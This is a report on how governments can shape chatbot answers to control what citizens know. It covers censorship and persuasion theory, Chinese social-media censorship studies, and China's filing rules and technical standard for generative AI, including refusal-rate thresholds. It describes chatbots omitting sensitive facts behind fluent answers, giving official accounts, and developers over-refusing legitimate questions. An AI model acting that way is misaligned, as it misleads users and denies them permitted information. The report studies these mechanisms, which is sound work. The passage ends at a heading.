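# How governments can use AI to control what citizens know and which sources they rely on

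## How a state can shape beliefs, and where AI gives it new control

A state practises information control when it deliberately shapes what its population can learn, say or know that others know. Governments did this through press licences, school textbooks and radio jamming, and later through search engines and social media. AI gives them new means of control. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots questions and read a finished answer instead of a newspaper or a page of links, and a government can influence that answer at several stages of its production. AI also lets officials sort what people say and generate human-like text in volumes that once required large staffs. Most of the direct evidence comes from China, which places explicit political limits on chatbots, though other governments can influence answers at many of the same stages.

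### Why control of sources differs from control of claims

People cannot check most of what they believe. A city resident can see that bread costs more than last year, but learns about the national inflation rate, the safety of a vaccine or the size of a crowd in another province second-hand, through media, schools, search engines, reference works and now AI assistants. These are a society's epistemic structures, the institutions and channels through which it forms and checks beliefs. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots as guides to elections, starts from the philosophical idea of epistemic agency, a person's ability to form, hold and revise beliefs independently. Good reasoning does not protect that ability if someone else has selected the information, because a careful voter can still reach the wrong conclusion from a doctored record.

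Suppose a government announces that 200 people joined a march that drew 20,000. A newspaper can contradict the figure, and so can a cousin who was there. But if the government also decides what newspapers print, which videos a search engine lists and what the encyclopedia says, a reader who checks the number will find it confirmed in all of them. The government may not even need a false number, since it can leave the march out of these sources. Controlling a source also lets the government influence what people believe about questions no official has thought of yet, because readers who trust a source on one question also trust it on the next.

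### Censorship, propaganda and the companies in between

*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of the research, divides methods of control into suppression and production. Suppression makes it harder or riskier to find, make or pass on information. Production increases the supply, visibility or apparent plausibility of information the regime prefers. Censorship here means removing or withholding information because a government requires it. Propaganda, which is material a state makes or promotes to win people to its view, is a form of production. In practice, censorship and propaganda overlap. The review cites research on China's public database of court judgments, from which selected criminal cases have disappeared. Each deletion is censorship, but the remaining archive also serves as propaganda for the fairness of the courts.

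Private companies carry out much of the state's control over information. Under delegated enforcement, the state sets the limits and companies must apply them or face penalties. When a limit is vague, a company has to guess where it lies, and it is usually in the company's interest to guess cautiously. Some go further than their orders. Talgatova describes Russian media companies that removed advertisements with anti-regime messages although no official had explicitly told them to. With AI, the developer is the company in this position. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a social media platform decides whether other people's posts may circulate, while an AI developer decides what the system itself will write or help someone do.

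In *Censored* (2018), a book on the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts divided censorship into fear, friction and flooding, according to how it acts on people. Fear deters people through punishment, as when a blogger goes to prison for a post and others who hear of it keep quiet. Friction makes information harder to reach without necessarily forbidding it. For example, a foreign news site may not load unless the reader uses special software to get around the block. Flooding buries an unwanted story under other material, such as thousands of cheerful posts about a parade on the day of a scandal.

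Fear is the method most people picture, but it has drawbacks for the censor. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts explains to Farrell that friction and flooding send people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious. They work best on the majority, who have little time for politics and will not put much effort into getting around an obstacle. Journalists and activists will make that effort, so the state reserves fear for them. According to New Books Network's summary of *Censored*, the two groups then know different things, which makes it harder for them to act together. Friction is weakest in a crisis, when ordinary people suddenly have a reason to look for information.

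### How a chatbot answer comes about, and where a state can step in

A chatbot is a service that a company builds around a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. The developer first collects and filters the text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how passages continue, and picks up facts, vocabulary and associations as it does. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, including what it declines to answer. These two stages produce a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. The company then runs the model inside a service, where it adds hidden instructions to each conversation, often lets the model search the web, and may filter both questions and answers.

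Take a user who types "What happened at last week's protest?"

The first point of control is the text available for pretraining. Training ended before this protest, but the model has learned about earlier ones, the police, the organisers, and the words writers use for such events. If independent outlets have closed and state media supply most of the text in the local language, the model may be more likely to write "riot" than "march". A government can cause this without contacting the developer. Researchers have found state-controlled media in training data.

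The next step is filtering the training data. Developers routinely discard spam and duplicates, and a state can require them to discard pages on banned subjects at the same time. The model may then not know that last week's protest fell on the anniversary of an earlier one.

In post-training, the developer can teach the model to decline questions about protests, change the subject, or give the official account. The first two are refusals, which here means any failure to give the requested answer, including returning nothing.

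Hidden instructions are quicker to change. A company could add a line one afternoon telling the model to rely on official statements about public gatherings, then delete it the next morning. The line could alter every answer about gatherings in between, and users would not see that it had been added or removed.

For a recent event, the search step probably matters most, because the facts have to come from the pages it returns. If censors have deleted the eyewitness reports, or the search index covers only approved outlets, even a model with no political training will summarise what is left. Peters and colleagues gave three models passages on the positions of political parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In one condition, they replaced a party's position with that of its most distant opponent. Scores for faithfulness to the supplied text barely changed, staying within one percentage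 point of the normal 97% in the German data. Such faithfulness is good when the source is honest, but it also lets whoever chooses the passage largely choose the answer. When the passage was missing, vague or in conflict with another, scores fell to 86%, 85% and 80%, and the models did worst at matching their certainty to the evidence. Censorship leaves similar gaps, vagueness and conflicts in the record, though eyewitness reports are messier than the party programmes used in the experiment.

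Service filters are software outside the model that blocks a user's question, a search result or a finished answer. A filter may block the question about the protest before it reaches the model, or remove a full and accurate answer just after the model writes it.

Last, the state decides which services are legal. A user who doubts one chatbot can check its answers against another's, unless every legal chatbot works under the same limits. A block on foreign services is friction in Roberts's sense, since a determined user can often get around it.

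These points differ in how far a restriction spreads. A filter or hidden instruction affects only the company's own service, but Liu and colleagues note that a restriction in the weights goes wherever the model is used. This matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and alter them. A company in Brazil or Germany that builds on such a model may inherit restrictions that another government wanted.

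These levers also differ in the power a government needs to use them. A government needs legal or commercial leverage over the developer to order changes in filtering, post-training or hidden instructions, but it needs only authority on its own territory to publish a great deal of text, delete pages at home or block a website. Democracies have some of these levers too, but courts and a free press can contest their use. Outsiders can seldom tell from one bad answer which lever produced it. Liu and colleagues could not separate the layers even with controlled experiments on ten models.

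### AI as a source, a tool and a learner

When a chatbot answers a question about a protest, AI is acting as a source. The state can influence people this way only if they ask, and only to the extent that they believe the answer.

A state can also use AI to manage what people say to one another. A classifier can read millions of posts and flag those that mention a gathering place. A ranking system can then push those posts down the feed, and an LLM can write posts about a parade to drown them out. This can affect even citizens who have never used a chatbot. In this role, AI mainly makes older methods cheaper, especially flooding, which used to require many paid writers to produce varied and plausible text.

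In the third role, AI is a learner. The state publishes large amounts of its own text online, which models learn from in pretraining or retrieve when they search the web. This requires no order to the developer and can affect users in countries where the state has no authority.

Evidence about one role of AI does not settle questions about the others. Even if a chatbot answers frankly about a massacre, the police may still use a similar model to find people who mention it. A biased answer also does not prove that anyone ordered the bias, since it may have come from the model's training text.

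### What sets an AI answer apart from a broadcast or a deleted post

Viewers of a state broadcast know that millions of others heard the same words. Opponents can record and rebut it, and historians can go back to it. An AI answer reaches one person, and its wording depends on the question, the language and the conversation so far. Two neighbours who ask about the same protest may get different accounts without knowing it.

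When a post is deleted, its author notices, some readers remember it, and researchers who saved a copy can count it as deleted, but only the user who asked sees a model's refusal, as Liu and colleagues observe. They add that a restriction on a model applies to requests rather than to a fixed stock of posts, so it covers every new phrasing, as well as everyday tasks that platform moderation never touched, such as translating a leaflet or drafting a petition.

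Fluency makes omissions harder to notice. Readers who see an error page know that something is missing, but a smooth paragraph on "traffic disruption in the city centre" gives them no such sign. Peters and colleagues distinguish three ways an answer can mislead: getting the content wrong, tilting the reader through framing and emphasis, and presenting unsettled evidence as settled. The first is the easiest for a fact-checker to catch. Roberts's *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) lists what people need in order to withstand censorship: awareness that it exists, a reason to look for more, and the means to get round it. An answer that looks complete makes people less aware of censorship and gives them less reason to look further.

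However, researchers can put a thousand questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, in several languages, whereas they cannot sit in on a newspaper's editorial meetings. Users can also press a chatbot for details or ask for the other side, which they cannot do with a broadcast. But researchers' tests measure only the answers to their own questions, and the record of what citizens ask and what they are told is in company logs.

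### How many people rely on AI for information

How much all of this matters depends on how widely people use AI. In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese trade report that relays Bloomberg. In China, generative AI had more than 700 million users by the end of June, over half the population, and 76% of them used it to answer questions. These are official figures reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

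Using AI to look things up is common and growing fast. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% of people across six countries had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used it for news. Many more people see AI answers without choosing to, with 57% having seen one in search results that week. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) showed that people who see a summary click through to websites less often.

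Chatbots are still a minor source of news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, finds that 10% of almost 100,000 people surveyed in 48 markets use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and 1% of people call AI their main source. Haner (2026) finds in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes and 65% never do. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% were asking chatbots about the vote before the 2026 midterm elections. A government that wants to reach most of its citizens with a message this year would still do better with television and social media. Its influence over AI answers would matter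 more for background questions, such as what an organisation is or what a law means.

People use AI more for convenience than out of trust. In Simon's survey, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using it, and 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. Yet 75% of those who asked it factual questions trusted the answers. The survey covered only democracies, so these attitudes may not hold where people expect the state to interfere.

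The Reuters Institute chapter reports that a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. A chatbot under state restrictions could steer people there away from outlets that would contradict it.

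## What theory predicts about rulers, information and dissent

A government that can influence chatbots, feeds and news has to decide how much to hide. Hiding everything unwelcome can also deprive rulers of information they need. Talgatova points out that autocrats face threats from both their own elites and the public, and cannot manage either threat without knowing what those people want.

Total control is also expensive. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, cite estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors in China, another 250,000 to 300,000 government-linked online commentators, and up to 1,000 censors at a single website. AI can replace much of this labour, but a ruler who suppresses all bad news may still fail to hear it, and citizens still stop believing a source that never reports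 any.

### Hidden opinions and sudden revolts

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) began with revolutions that almost nobody saw coming: the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. The fall of the Shah of Iran surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the uprising from exile.

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people who dislike the government pretend in public to support it because honesty is risky. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argues that before the East European revolutions of 1989, people who hid their dislike misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising. Their silence gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility", because each person saw obedient neighbours and concluded that resistance was hopeless.

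An unpopular government can fall quickly, and a censor may have to do very little to save it. Suppose ten neighbours all want the government gone, but each will protest only after seeing enough others do so. The first will go out alone, the second needs to see one protester, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first neighbour goes out, which brings out the second, and soon all ten are in the street. Now suppose that the police take the first protester away before anyone looks out of the window, and censors delete the only photograph. The second neighbour sees an empty street and stays in, and so do the other eight, although all ten still want the government gone.

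Suppose the first of ten neighbours will protest alone, the second will join after seeing one protester, the third after seeing two, and so on. Censors can stop this protest after it has begun by hiding one person. If they hide the fifth protester, the sixth neighbour sees only four people instead of the five he needs, and stays home. Hiding one person works only because each neighbour would otherwise see exactly as many protesters as he needs. If an eleventh neighbour were also willing to protest alone, and the censors hid one of the two who went out first, the others would still see enough people to keep joining. Nobody knows the real thresholds in advance, so neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how close a society is to a revolt. This is also a weakness of the theory, which explains why revolutions surprise people but gives little help in predicting one.

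In the example, people join because numbers make them safer. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann adds that a crowd signals how many others are unhappy and how bad the government is. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) studies 42 Monday demonstrations in the East German city of Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which each protest made public some of people's private views of the regime. In her theory, people compare the crowd with the one they expected. A march of 20,000 encourages them if they expected 2,000 and disappoints them if they expected 50,000. They also look at who came. Radicals will protest against almost any government, so a crowd of moderates is better evidence of widespread discontent.

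The East German record fits this account. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) recounts that half a million people joined a revolt in June 1953, the state crushed it, and mass demonstrations disappeared for 36 years. In autumn 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row. More than 300,000 came on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. A censor who wanted to weaken such a signal would understate the size of the crowd and describe its members as extremists, for example through a chatbot answer that calls them "a few hundred hooligans".

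Protest also depends on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Suppose ten neighbours each receive a private letter reporting that the mayor stole the school's money. Each knows about the theft but cannot be sure that the other nine do. If someone reads the letter aloud in the square, they all know that the others heard it too. The public reading is more dangerous to the mayor, even though it reveals the same facts. Liu and colleagues, who draw on Kuran and Lohmann, likewise argue that the threat to a regime comes from shared expectations and not from criticism as such. On this reasoning, a ruler might tolerate a truthful chatbot answer more easily than a truthful broadcast, because users would not learn that anyone else had asked.

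### What Chinese censors removed from social media

If these theories are right, censors should worry less about insults to the government than about anything that might bring people together. King and colleagues tested this on Chinese social media. They compared the common view that censors delete criticism with the hypothesis that censors delete posts that could spur collective action, whether the posts support or oppose the government.

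Researchers used software to download posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, usually before the censors got to them, and checked later which had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a video game, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. They found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. When the event involved protest, or people or causes that had led to protest before, the share of posts that censors deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points. The share fell slightly when the event was ordinary news or a government policy.

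The researchers then sorted posts by whether they attacked or supported the state. Censors deleted about 80% of both kinds on three collective-action events, and about 10% of both kinds on three policy topics. One post that survived accused the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi province, of shameless greed and said its officials all had mistresses. Censors deleted a post that praised the state's housing demolition policy because it concerned a bombing over demolitions in the city of Fuzhou. They also removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt. So they removed much more than calls to organise. King and colleagues suggest that it is easier to judge whether a topic is dangerous than to judge each post. Two kinds of post were exceptions to this pattern, because censors deleted pornography and criticism of themselves at a high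 rate all the time.

This method could not detect posts that websites had blocked before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote 1,200 posts of their own and submitted them to 100 sites in 2013, assigning the content to accounts at random. Writing about a collective-action event made censorship 20 to 40 percentage points more likely than writing about another current event. Whether the post supported or attacked the government made no consistent difference.

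The experiment also showed that the software of the time was crude. Automatic review held back 40% of the posts, but its keyword lists could not reliably identify the ones about protest, and it caught slightly more pro-government posts than anti-government ones. People made the selective decisions about what to censor. When the team set up its own social media site to learn how censorship worked, the software company's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

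Later researchers have narrowed the finding. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for criticism of its proposals. Leaving those posts up is weak evidence that officials tolerate criticism they did not request. The objection seems to apply less to the 2014 experiment, whose topics included a stock market crash and an investigation of a provincial vice governor. According to Talgatova, Shao's *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) shows that censors are more lenient towards complaints about the government's performance than towards challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule.

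Censors also appear to let through many posts about protest. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, found more than 2.5 million posts with protest keywords from 2009 to 2013 on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. When they read samples on different kinds of collective action, only a third to a half of the posts covered actual events. Censors may also have deleted some posts after the researchers downloaded them. Even so, hundreds of thousands of posts about protests were probably visible for a time.

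The evidence still supports the weaker claim that Chinese censors in those years were harder on protest than on complaints about policies and local officials. Liu and colleagues find traces of the same distinction in chatbots' refusals. But neither King study measured how many people kept quiet out of fear, and China has tightened its controls since 2013. A state with fewer censors may be unable to select this carefully and may block a whole platform instead.

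### Rulers who want to look competent

Deleting news of protests stops discontented people from finding one another, but a ruler would do even better if people were not discontented. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman use the term "informational autocrats" for rulers who stay in power more by appearing competent than by terrorizing people. Open brutality can harm such rulers because a competent leader should not need it. Talgatova notes that Guriev and Treisman treat propaganda as an alternative to repression, whereas Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin argued in 2025 that the two support each other and often increase together. For instance, jailing a journalist removes someone who could have exposed the propaganda.

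Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011, shows how propaganda can work even on people who know where it comes from. Suppose citizens think there is a 0.3 chance that their government is competent, and will support it if their estimate rises to at least 0.5. They cannot observe competence, but a state news outlet reports that the government is either "good" or "bad". The ruler sets the rule for when the outlet gives each report, and citizens know this rule.

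| Reporting rule | Chance of a "good" report | Belief in competence after "good" | Chance that citizens support the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Always "good" | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Good" for a competent government, and with probability 3/7 for an incompetent one | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The last row can be worked out using 100 hypothetical governments, 30 of them competent. The outlet reports "good" for all 30 and for 3/7 of the other 70, which is another 30. Half of the 60 "good" reports are true, so a citizen who hears one puts the chance of competence at exactly 0.5 and supports the government. Any more lying would push this chance below 0.5, and support would collapse. The ruler gets twice as much support as under honest reporting, even though citizens know how often the outlet lies.

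Suppose a share *s* of citizens see an independent source that reveals the truth. They support only the 30 competent governments, while everyone else still supports 60. Average support is 0.3*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*), or 0.6 − 0.3*s*. If 40% of citizens have the independent source, average support is 0.48. If the ruler cuts that share to 10%, average support rises to 0.57. If a government needs a majority to survive, an incompetent one with a "good" report keeps it until half the population has the independent source, because everyone without that source still supports the government. This assumes that the informed citizens do not tell the others.

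The example also assumes that the ruler commits to the reporting rule before knowing what there is to report, and then keeps to it. Without that commitment, an incompetent ruler would order a "good" report every time. Citizens would expect this, ignore the reports and withdraw their support. A ruler may therefore benefit from a news outlet independent enough to publish some bad news. A state-influenced chatbot could gain trust in the same way by answering many questions honestly, but the ruler would still be tempted to change its instructions in a crisis.

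In this model, cheaper propaganda does not help the ruler, because citizens' trust depends on how often the outlet lies and not on how much it publishes. AI would help the ruler by reducing *s*, for example if people relied on a chatbot that the state could influence instead of visiting independent sites. Real people are often less careful than the citizens in the example. If they do not know how often the outlet lies, the ruler can have it lie more often without losing their trust.

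### What an elite might do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) assumes that an elite can move public opinion wherever it likes if it pays enough, and that AI is lowering the cost. The model has two possible policies. In each period, chance determines which one the elite prefers, and the elite needs the support of at least half the public to carry it out. The cost of moving opinion rises faster than the distance it moves.

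Suppose that getting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite, and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs 10*x*². If 70% of people favour the other policy, the elite has to shift 20% of the public to reach an even split. It does so because the cost, 0.4, is less than the policy is worth. With no future to plan for, it stops there, since shifting more people would add cost without benefit. If persuasion were ten times as expensive, the same shift would cost 4, more than the policy is worth, and the elite would leave opinion alone.

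The elite may want the opposite policy next year, and an even split also lets it get either one at almost no cost. It therefore has a reason to divide the public even when most people currently agree with it. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

The result changes if two opposed elites take turns in power, because an even split is just as convenient for the rival. The elite in power may prefer to build a majority too large for the rival to reverse. If moving a share *x* of the public costs 100*x*², the rival will pay to move at most 10%, so a majority of 60% is safe. At 10*x*², the rival will move up to about 32%, so a safe majority is about 82%. Below 4*x*², even unanimous support is not safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, expensive persuasion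 can preserve broad agreement, while cheap persuasion again draws elites towards an even split.

Kunievsky assumes, without testing, that persuasion works. Citizens in the model never notice the manipulation or stop trusting its source. Polarisation means only an even split over one policy, so the model leaves out hatred between groups and the violence it can cause. The result also depends on the elite's preferences changing unpredictably, since an elite that always wanted the same policy would have little reason to keep the public divided. The model describes a democracy with majority rule. An autocrat might also find a public divided over tax policy convenient, but if half the public opposed the regime itself, one visible protest could set off a cascade of others.

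This model and the Bayesian example lead to different predictions about the value of cheap AI text. A million extra messages could change a country's politics if cost limits persuasion, but they may change very little if the limit is credibility.

### The ruler's dilemma, and whether AI eases it

Both models assume that the ruler knows what people believe, which Kuran's theory gives reason to doubt. People who hide their opinions from their neighbours will also hide them from pollsters and officials, and the revolutions of 1989 surprised Eastern Europe's leaders too. Censorship adds to the problem, since a deleted complaint about an unsafe school may never reach the minister who could have the school repaired. The ruler's dilemma is that the fear and censorship that keep the public quiet also hide failures from the ruler. Elected governments face a milder version because elections, courts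 and a free press bring them bad news whether they want it or not.

Rulers who tolerate some criticism can recover part of the information they would otherwise lose. Qin and colleagues explain that Chinese local officials control the local press and can distort internal reports, so the central government has trouble learning about their failures. Social media gave it another source. In their 2017 study, Weibo posts predicted most protests and strikes a day ahead, and identified particular politicians up to a year before they first faced legal action for corruption. Local governments could also use the posts. In May 2013, people in Chengdu called online for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. The city government made that weekend working days and ordered students to attend school. A few hundred people turned up, compared with more than 10,000 at a similar protest in Kunming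 that day.

But citizens could read these posts too. Qin, Strömberg and Wu estimated how much Weibo helped protests spread from city to city in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024). They measured the ties between cities by how often users in one reposted messages from the other on unrelated topics, and controlled for links that predated Weibo. Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days by 34% of its average level. They estimate that the largest wave of protests in 2013 reached cities with nearly 15% of China's population, and would have reached 6% without Weibo.

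Hardly any of the posts gave a time or place to meet. Most described the cause of a protest, such as corruption or unpaid wages, and expressed anger. In the example of the ten neighbours, the censors had removed the invitations but left the protesters visible. The figures are estimates from observational data, and the list of protests comes from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster based in Washington. Still, they suggest that a ruler who leaves such complaints online for officials to read also helps protests spread.

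AI could weaken this trade-off by sorting posts more precisely. The keyword filters of 2013 could not separate a complaint from news of a protest, but Liu and colleagues find that language models can tell criticism from coordination. A state could leave up a complaint about unpaid wages and delete the sentence that mentions a crowd outside the factory. Chatbots might help a ruler even more. Other workers can read a complaint on Weibo, but only the company, and the state if the company shares its records, can see what someone asks a chatbot about unpaid wages. Officials could learn that wages had gone unpaid across a whole district without the workers learning about one another. This would work only if people confided in a system they might suspect of reporting them.

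Leaving enforcement to developers could undo some of this advantage. Liu and colleagues argue that cautious developers may block even criticism that state censors would leave up. Users who are repeatedly refused may stop asking, and the ruler would then lose the information in their questions.

AI systems that learn from falsified opinions could leave a ruler more ignorant than before. Suppose 60 of every 100 citizens oppose the government, but only 10 admit it. A system trained on posts and surveys will report 10% opposition, and more data will only make that wrong figure look more certain. If the police then question those 10 and half of them fall silent, the system will report 5%. Officials will think they have halved opposition, though all 60 still oppose the government.

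However, an AI system can learn from events even when people lie about their opinions. Qin and colleagues, for example, checked their predictions against actual protests and corruption charges. Learning from events works best when they happen often, as strikes over unpaid wages do in China. Revolts against a whole regime are rare. A system trained on East German records from 1954 to the summer of 1989 would have had no mass demonstrations to learn from. AI is therefore likely to help a ruler more with local grievances and corrupt officials than with judging how many people would turn against the regime once they saw others do so.

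## China's rules for chatbots and the filters that carry them out

Theory suggests that an autocrat has more to fear from people who can coordinate than from people who only complain. Chinese regulators guard against both. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services together with six other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. These rules are the basis of the most detailed written system for controlling what chatbots tell the public.

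Article 4 requires services to "uphold the core socialist values", according to the translation quoted in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues. It also bans content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism and harmony as well as democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. Engineers cannot test a chatbot against a list like that, so most of the practical detail comes from a filing procedure and a technical standard.

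### Which services need approval

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The duty covers services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The mobilisation wording echoes the fear of collective action that King, Pan and Roberts inferred from deleted social media posts. The category is wide because almost any general-purpose chatbot could influence opinion.

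To offer its own model to the public, a company files it with the national regulator. If an app only passes users' questions to a model that another company has filed, its developer registers with a local office instead. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The September and October additions included three services that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction. Each app has to display the name and filing number of the model behind it, which lets an inspector trace a bad answer to the model's developer.

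According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the register held 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year. Companies therefore added almost 500 more in the first ten months of 2026. Foreign companies use the same procedure. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 that extended its service, Apple Intelligence, to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

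China had no general AI law as of early November 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on a comprehensive one. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026), calls it a foundation for governing AI. But chatbot companies still work mainly under rules that the government called "interim" in 2023.

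### From 31 risks to a filtered training set

The technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies that have to follow the standard helped to write it, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, as did a research institute of the police ministry.

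An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The eight in the first group concern the core socialist values and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining social stability, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Another nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are badly wrong answers and useless answers from sensitive services such as medical advice.

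Regulators in many democracies would find most of this list familiar, except perhaps "harming the national image", which could cover an accurate report of a famine or a massacre. The first group ends with a catch-all for any other content that laws prohibit, so a developer can never be sure of having covered everything.

Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a published dataset, the developer has to take a random sample of it and estimate how much of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the 29 risks in the first four groups. If the share is above 5%, the developer may not collect anything from that source. Otherwise, it samples the data again after collecting it and applies the same limit.

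If 600 of a Taiwanese news site's 10,000 pages contain banned political material, the share is 6%, and the developer has to give up the whole site, including the football results and recipes. If only 400 pages were objectionable, the developer could use the site and filter those pages out. The rule can exclude a whole source because of a small part of what it publishes, and a model will then have less data on every subject the source covers. A site full of pornography or pirated books would also fail, so an exclusion is not always political.

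Developers may use foreign text, which here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. The standard gives no ratio. They then filter all the training data with keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. Passing the assessment requires at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items to be clean when people check it, and at least 98% of a larger sample when software does.

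Similar controls apply to post-training. People who label example answers must attend training on the rules and pass an assessment. At least one reviewer must approve every example that developers use to make answers safer. Developers must also treat the safety of a model's answers as one of the main measures of its quality throughout training.

Training data is much harder to inspect than a chatbot's answers, and outsiders can't easily tell how closely companies follow the rules on it. In its introduction, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter data rules in such a competitive industry. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, is based on the May 2024 draft. In it, an anonymous Beijing tech worker says companies can use forbidden data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on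 tracing where data came from are difficult to enforce.

### Questions a model must refuse, and questions it must answer

To check the chatbot's answers, the developer builds a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and updates it at least once a week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the values group and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer has to think of most of the words itself. It also writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

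| What the check measures | Size of the question bank | Questions drawn for the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

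When the standard was still a draft, Bit Wise reported its 95% mark for refusals and added that NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises clients to reach 97%. In a test of 300 questions, that is at least 285 refusals for the standard and 291 for NetEase's advice. The final text keeps the 95% mark, but anyone who knows only that figure might conclude that the safest chatbot refuses everything political.

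The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The bank of questions it should answer must include at least 20 on each of several subjects, including China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that declined every question about the Communist Party could therefore score 100% on the refusal test and still fail by exceeding the 5% limit on unnecessary refusals.

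A developer therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers to some questions as well as to refuse others. For example, the model should answer a question about the history of Chinese land reform, but without content that harms the national image. The easiest way to do both may be to give the official account. The model can also leave out sensitive facts, because a reply counts as acceptable if it contains none of the listed risks, even if it is a history of Beijing that omits 1989.

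The standard's accuracy requirement gives only limited protection against this. Developers must bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That is a reasonable test for a question about chemistry, but China's mainstream view of a political event is partly a product of earlier censorship.

The 90% mark applies to what the model writes, before any other software processes it. A model could therefore meet it with as many as 100 forbidden answers in a test of 1,000, and a company that put such a model online without further protection would be taking a large risk. Service filters can catch many of these answers.

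Once the chatbot is public, the company must also monitor its users. It must scan their questions with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and announce that it will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. It must employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. If the model runs on a phone, the software must check answers on the device, keep safety logs that the company can retrieve, and download new keywords when the phone is online. In Roberts's terms, a refusal is friction, and the threat of suspension adds some fear. The standard does not tell companies to report users to the police, though other laws may require it.

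### How a "recommended" standard gains force

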